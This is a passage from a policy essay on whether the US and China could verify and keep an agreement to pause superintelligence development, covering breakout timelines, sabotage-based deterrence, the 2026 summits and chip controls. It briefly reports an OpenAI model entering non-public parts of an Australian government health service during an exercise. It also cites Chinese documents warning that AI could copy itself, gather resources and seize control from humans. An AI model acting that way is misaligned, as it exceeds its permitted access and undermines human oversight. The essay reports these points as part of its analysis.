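A pause also becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret project that starts later goes faster. If it starts after a year of pause, the follower needs 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years it needs 5.7.

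Each side must then detect cheating sooner, which costs more. By month 19, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point until almost month 32, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating takes 2.7 times as much monitoring.

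Gan counts the leader as beaten once the follower passes the point where the leader stopped. But if winning means reaching the end of the race first, the follower's breakout fails in the same example, because the leader restarts and overtakes the follower.

Inspections could also expose a country's secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare because monitoring open enough to prove compliance often reveals a country's defences. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to inspect on its own. That looks optimistic when companies use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to train models. Aschenbrenner would also find it hard to accept Chinese inspectors, since he wants to lock foreign spies out of American laboratories.

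These are strong objections to a long pause that leaves millions of chips running and more on the way, but they are weaker evidence that breakout would work. A government that broke out openly, using all its chips, would alert its rival immediately, and both would be racing again. To gain a head start, it would have to hide the work, which would limit it to a small part of its computing power.

Aschenbrenner himself treats computing power for experiments as the main constraint on an intelligence explosion. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research. If so, a hidden project with a hundredth of the chips would move at a tenth of the speed, and an intelligence explosion that took an open national project one year would take the hidden one ten. A major algorithmic discovery could make this estimate wrong, but a cheater would be gambling on making one.

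Governments can also make breakout slower. Capping chip production would stop the growth that shortens Gan's response time. Scher and colleagues say that if countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. They propose keeping the chips because people want to use today's AI, even though this shortens the warning time.

### Sabotage as an alternative to trust

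Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reject both a voluntary moratorium and an American Manhattan Project for AI. They think countries would ignore a treaty that nobody could verify, and that if the US started a project meant to dominate China, China would attack it before it was finished. They propose that each country deter the others by making clear that it will disable any rival project that threatens to dominate other countries or escape human control. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the current situation.

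The threats would escalate from spying to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks, and finally to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country could not easily protect itself, because building underground would take three to five times as long and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

Sabotage has a clear advantage over responding to a cheat by racing, because the victim avoids the risks of a race. It may also be a weaker punishment, since a country that loses only some equipment can try again. Suppose that in the first version of the game, sabotage returns both countries to restraint and lowers the cheater's payoff by 0.1 because of damaged equipment. Cheating then yields 0.9 − 0.2*d*, so the chance of detection has to exceed 50%, rather than 21%, to deter cheating.

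Deterrence also needs much of the monitoring that a treaty needs. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability requires that each side can see enough of its rival's projects and has enough ability to sabotage them. The precedents it cites include the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Germany's, but neither target could retaliate as China could. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want inspections, partly so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs chatbots.

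The arrangement may not last, either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that better security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks useless. Each government would then have to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing, which is dangerous when its intelligence is uncertain.

Both governments would also need to know which activities would provoke an attack. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI researchers disagreed about whether red lines for automated research would work, and even supporters found them hard to define. A concrete rule is easier to enforce but may miss the danger, since ordinary software improvements can also speed up AI research. A treaty would have the same problem, but it could at least give the two governments a forum to argue over a borderline project before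 either attacked it.

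## Would Beijing and Washington make a deal?

Even a stable agreement needs two governments willing to sign it. That depends on whether the CCP takes loss of control seriously, whether Washington would offer a deal, and whether both would keep it. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Mowshowitz had much evidence on these questions in 2024. There is more now because Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time.

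### Does the party fear losing control?

Three months after Aschenbrenner published, a Chinese government standards committee issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). The framework's list of future risks includes AI systems that gather resources on their own, copy themselves and try to seize control from humans.

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

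These documents are much better evidence than Aschenbrenner's second-hand story about a conference. They show that the idea is respectable within the party, but not that Xi bases his plans on it. They also don't refute Aschenbrenner's fourth premise, because leaders who fear an intelligence explosion may still want China to have the first one.

Chinese conduct is harder to interpret. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing has been courting other countries with open-source AI. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so a government preoccupied with losing control might be expected to hesitate before releasing one. These models are not superintelligent, though, so releasing them is weak evidence of how China would treat one that was.

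Xi has at least been consistent in public. He told Trump in Shenzhen in November that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He had made the same point in Washington in September. The phrase commits China to very little, because a country could race towards superintelligence while sincerely intending to keep humans in charge of it.

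### What the summits produced

American and Chinese officials held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans rather than AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Thorbecke (2026) notes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the governments agreed to resume official talks on AI safety after a halt of about two years.

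The new talks began in September 2026, alongside trade negotiations. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese government's list of results. Under the seventh item, the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI to "exchange views on risks and benefits", meet again in November, and open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

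The White House fact sheet describes the same arrangement but calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The fact sheet doesn't define "incident", as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

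In June, during an internal exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might mistake it for an American attack. Washington could prevent that by warning Beijing, but only if officials had already agreed to call about such events.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped for more from the dialogue, saying before Shenzhen that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing these methods would be useful, and the two sides could do some of it without revealing how they build their models.

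After meeting Xi on 19 November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's later column, *The AI arms race has a new front*. The two leaders talked about superintelligence without discussing what it meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Bessent was more specific the next day, saying both leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions neither that agreement nor any guardrails. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

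By the 17th, the governments had not announced a separate date for the November exchange. In early December there was still no public sign that it had taken place or produced anything beyond what the leaders said in Shenzhen.

At the two summits, Beijing and Washington agreed to talk and to warn each other about accidents, but neither summit produced a published limit on AI development or any means of verification. Talks and warnings make a misunderstanding less likely, but they don't slow either country's progress. Their success therefore shows that the two governments can cooperate when they have to give up little. A pause would require them to give up much more, and neither government has publicly offered one.

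Some observers had predicted roughly this. Before the Washington summit, Campbell (2026) argued in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that one on the most dangerous risks might be possible.

### Would Beijing keep a bargain?

Hawks can point to two promises Xi made on a visit to the United States in September 2015. He said publicly that China did not intend to militarise the islands it was building up in the South China Sea, but China later put missiles on them. He and Barack Obama also agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, and by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking that agreement too.

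The hacking case is the closer parallel to AI, and its evidence is more mixed than it sounds. In 2016 the security firm FireEye reported that Chinese break-ins had fallen sharply, although the fall began before the agreement. Neither side had inspectors, and by 2018 the trade relationship that gave Beijing a reason to comply was getting worse. The case is a good reason not to rely on an unverified Chinese promise about AI, but a much weaker reason to think that China would break an agreement whose violations the United States could detect and punish.

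A newer complaint concerns distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, two weeks before Xi's visit, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

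The Chinese defence is partly right. Developers everywhere use distillation, and it is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. A company's breach of a supplier's terms does not show that its government would violate a treaty. Still, a treaty would require Beijing to restrain its own AI companies, and in this case it chose to defend them.

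The suspicion that China would use negotiations to catch up has some expert support. After the first Trump–Xi summit of 2026, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, wrote in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* that Xi's talk of "strategic stability" appeared aimed at buying time and heading off new tariffs and export controls.

That may well be Xi's aim, but the United States kept up the pressure on China while the two countries talked. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover data centres outside China where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

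### Would Washington offer one?

Mowshowitz suspected that American unwillingness would be the bigger obstacle, and some of the evidence from 2026 supports that. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the September summit while Trump resisted them. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

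Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed dialogue with China but said it must not "drift toward global governance", and he rejected any "globalist scheme of control". An agreement with inspectors would not need a world body, since Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missiles without one. But an administration that talks this way would find it awkward to let Chinese officials into American data centres.

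Xi's greater enthusiasm doesn't prove greater good faith, because the country that is behind gives up less by asking everyone to be careful. Trump was resisting guardrails in September, but eight weeks later he said that some were needed. This change suggests that American policy is less fixed than Aschenbrenner's prediction implies. It also suggests to a Chinese negotiator that the policy could change back.

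Beijing has other reasons to doubt that Washington would keep a deal. Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. A president can abandon most agreements made without Congress, and a formal treaty would need approval from two thirds of the Senate.

Public opinion might make restraint easier for Washington. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026) cites a poll in which roughly two thirds of Americans oppose building data centres. Local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Much of this anger is about electricity bills, not superintelligence, and García Herrero concludes that neither government intends to slow down. But a president who wanted to limit construction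 would have more support than Aschenbrenner could have expected in 2024.

### Leverage before talks

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the best-known case for gaining leverage first. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposes that a coalition of democracies secure a clear advantage in AI, partly by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace.

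*On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) adds that a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI systems can help build better AI systems. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would give democracies extra time to build powerful AI more carefully.

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from these policies. Still, the policies have an advantage over a treaty because they don't depend on trusting anyone in Beijing. If a Chinese company can't buy chips, it can't use them, whatever its government has promised.

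Washington has adopted much of this programme. Bessent says the most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which he calls second-tier. In November the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about the agreement, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles (Zeng, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

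Critics think such measures destroy the cooperation they are supposed to make possible. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another way to contain the country's technology. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators also expect further restrictions to push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Consistent with this, Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

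Events in 2026 do not support the strongest version of this criticism, because Beijing kept talking despite American pressure. China held AI talks within two weeks of the distillation accusation, and Xi called for more coordination on AI safety three days after the new chip rules. That pressure could still make Beijing refuse the harder terms a real agreement would need, such as inspections of its chip factories, which would show Washington exactly where further restrictions would hurt.

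The hawkish argument also has a gap, because chip controls give the United States leverage only if it would relax them in return for something. If the controls will stay in place however China behaves, China has no reason to make concessions to have them removed. Amodei's buffer requires the controls to last for years, which leaves the United States little to trade. Thorbecke's approach has a similar problem. She wants safety talks kept separate from the economic contest so that existential risks do not become bargaining chips, but that would exclude the concession Beijing probably wants most.

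The United States could offer to sell China more AI chips on the condition that inspectors could verify where the chips went and how China used them. Hawks would object that China would keep the chips if the agreement collapsed. That is a serious drawback, and Washington would have to weigh it against the chance that China will eventually make comparable chips that nobody inspects.

### How large is the American lead?

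The lead-first strategy works only if the US has a lead that both governments recognise. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the best Chinese models were still some months behind at the end of the year. A seven-month lead is tight by Aschenbrenner's standard, since he thought two months would leave no margin for safety and two years would be comfortable.

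The gap in hardware is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI compares one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese site has about 7% of the American one's computing capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Aschenbrenner expected power to be the tighter limit in a race, which would have favoured China, but so far chips have mattered more.

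A seven-month lead could therefore grow during an intelligence explosion. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power doubles the pace of research. On that assumption, a project with 7% of its rival's computing power would move at about a quarter of the rival's speed and need almost four years to do what the rival did in one.

That comparison overstates the American advantage, because China could combine several sites. If it combined a quarter of the American total (an invented figure), it would move at half the speed and need two years. Starting seven months late, it would finish 19 months after the United States. If it stole the American model at the outset, it would start at the same time and finish 12 months behind. Continued theft would shrink the gap further.

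The lead-first strategy looks more feasible on these numbers than on the gap between today's models. But the numbers depend heavily on stopping American methods from reaching China. One American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the United States could widen its lead by guarding its models better, without further restrictions on chips.

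Even with a larger lead, Washington would have to choose to use it for safety, and in September Trump cited American leadership as a reason not to add guardrails. The leading companies are also racing each other, and Thorbecke thinks they feel more pressure from their American competitors than from China. If so, none of them can use the national lead to slow down without risking falling behind the others, unless Washington makes the others slow down too.

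The two sides also disagree about who is winning. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are years behind. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Some of that is propaganda, but if Xi believes even part of it, he has no reason yet to accept the terms Aschenbrenner would offer a defeated rival.
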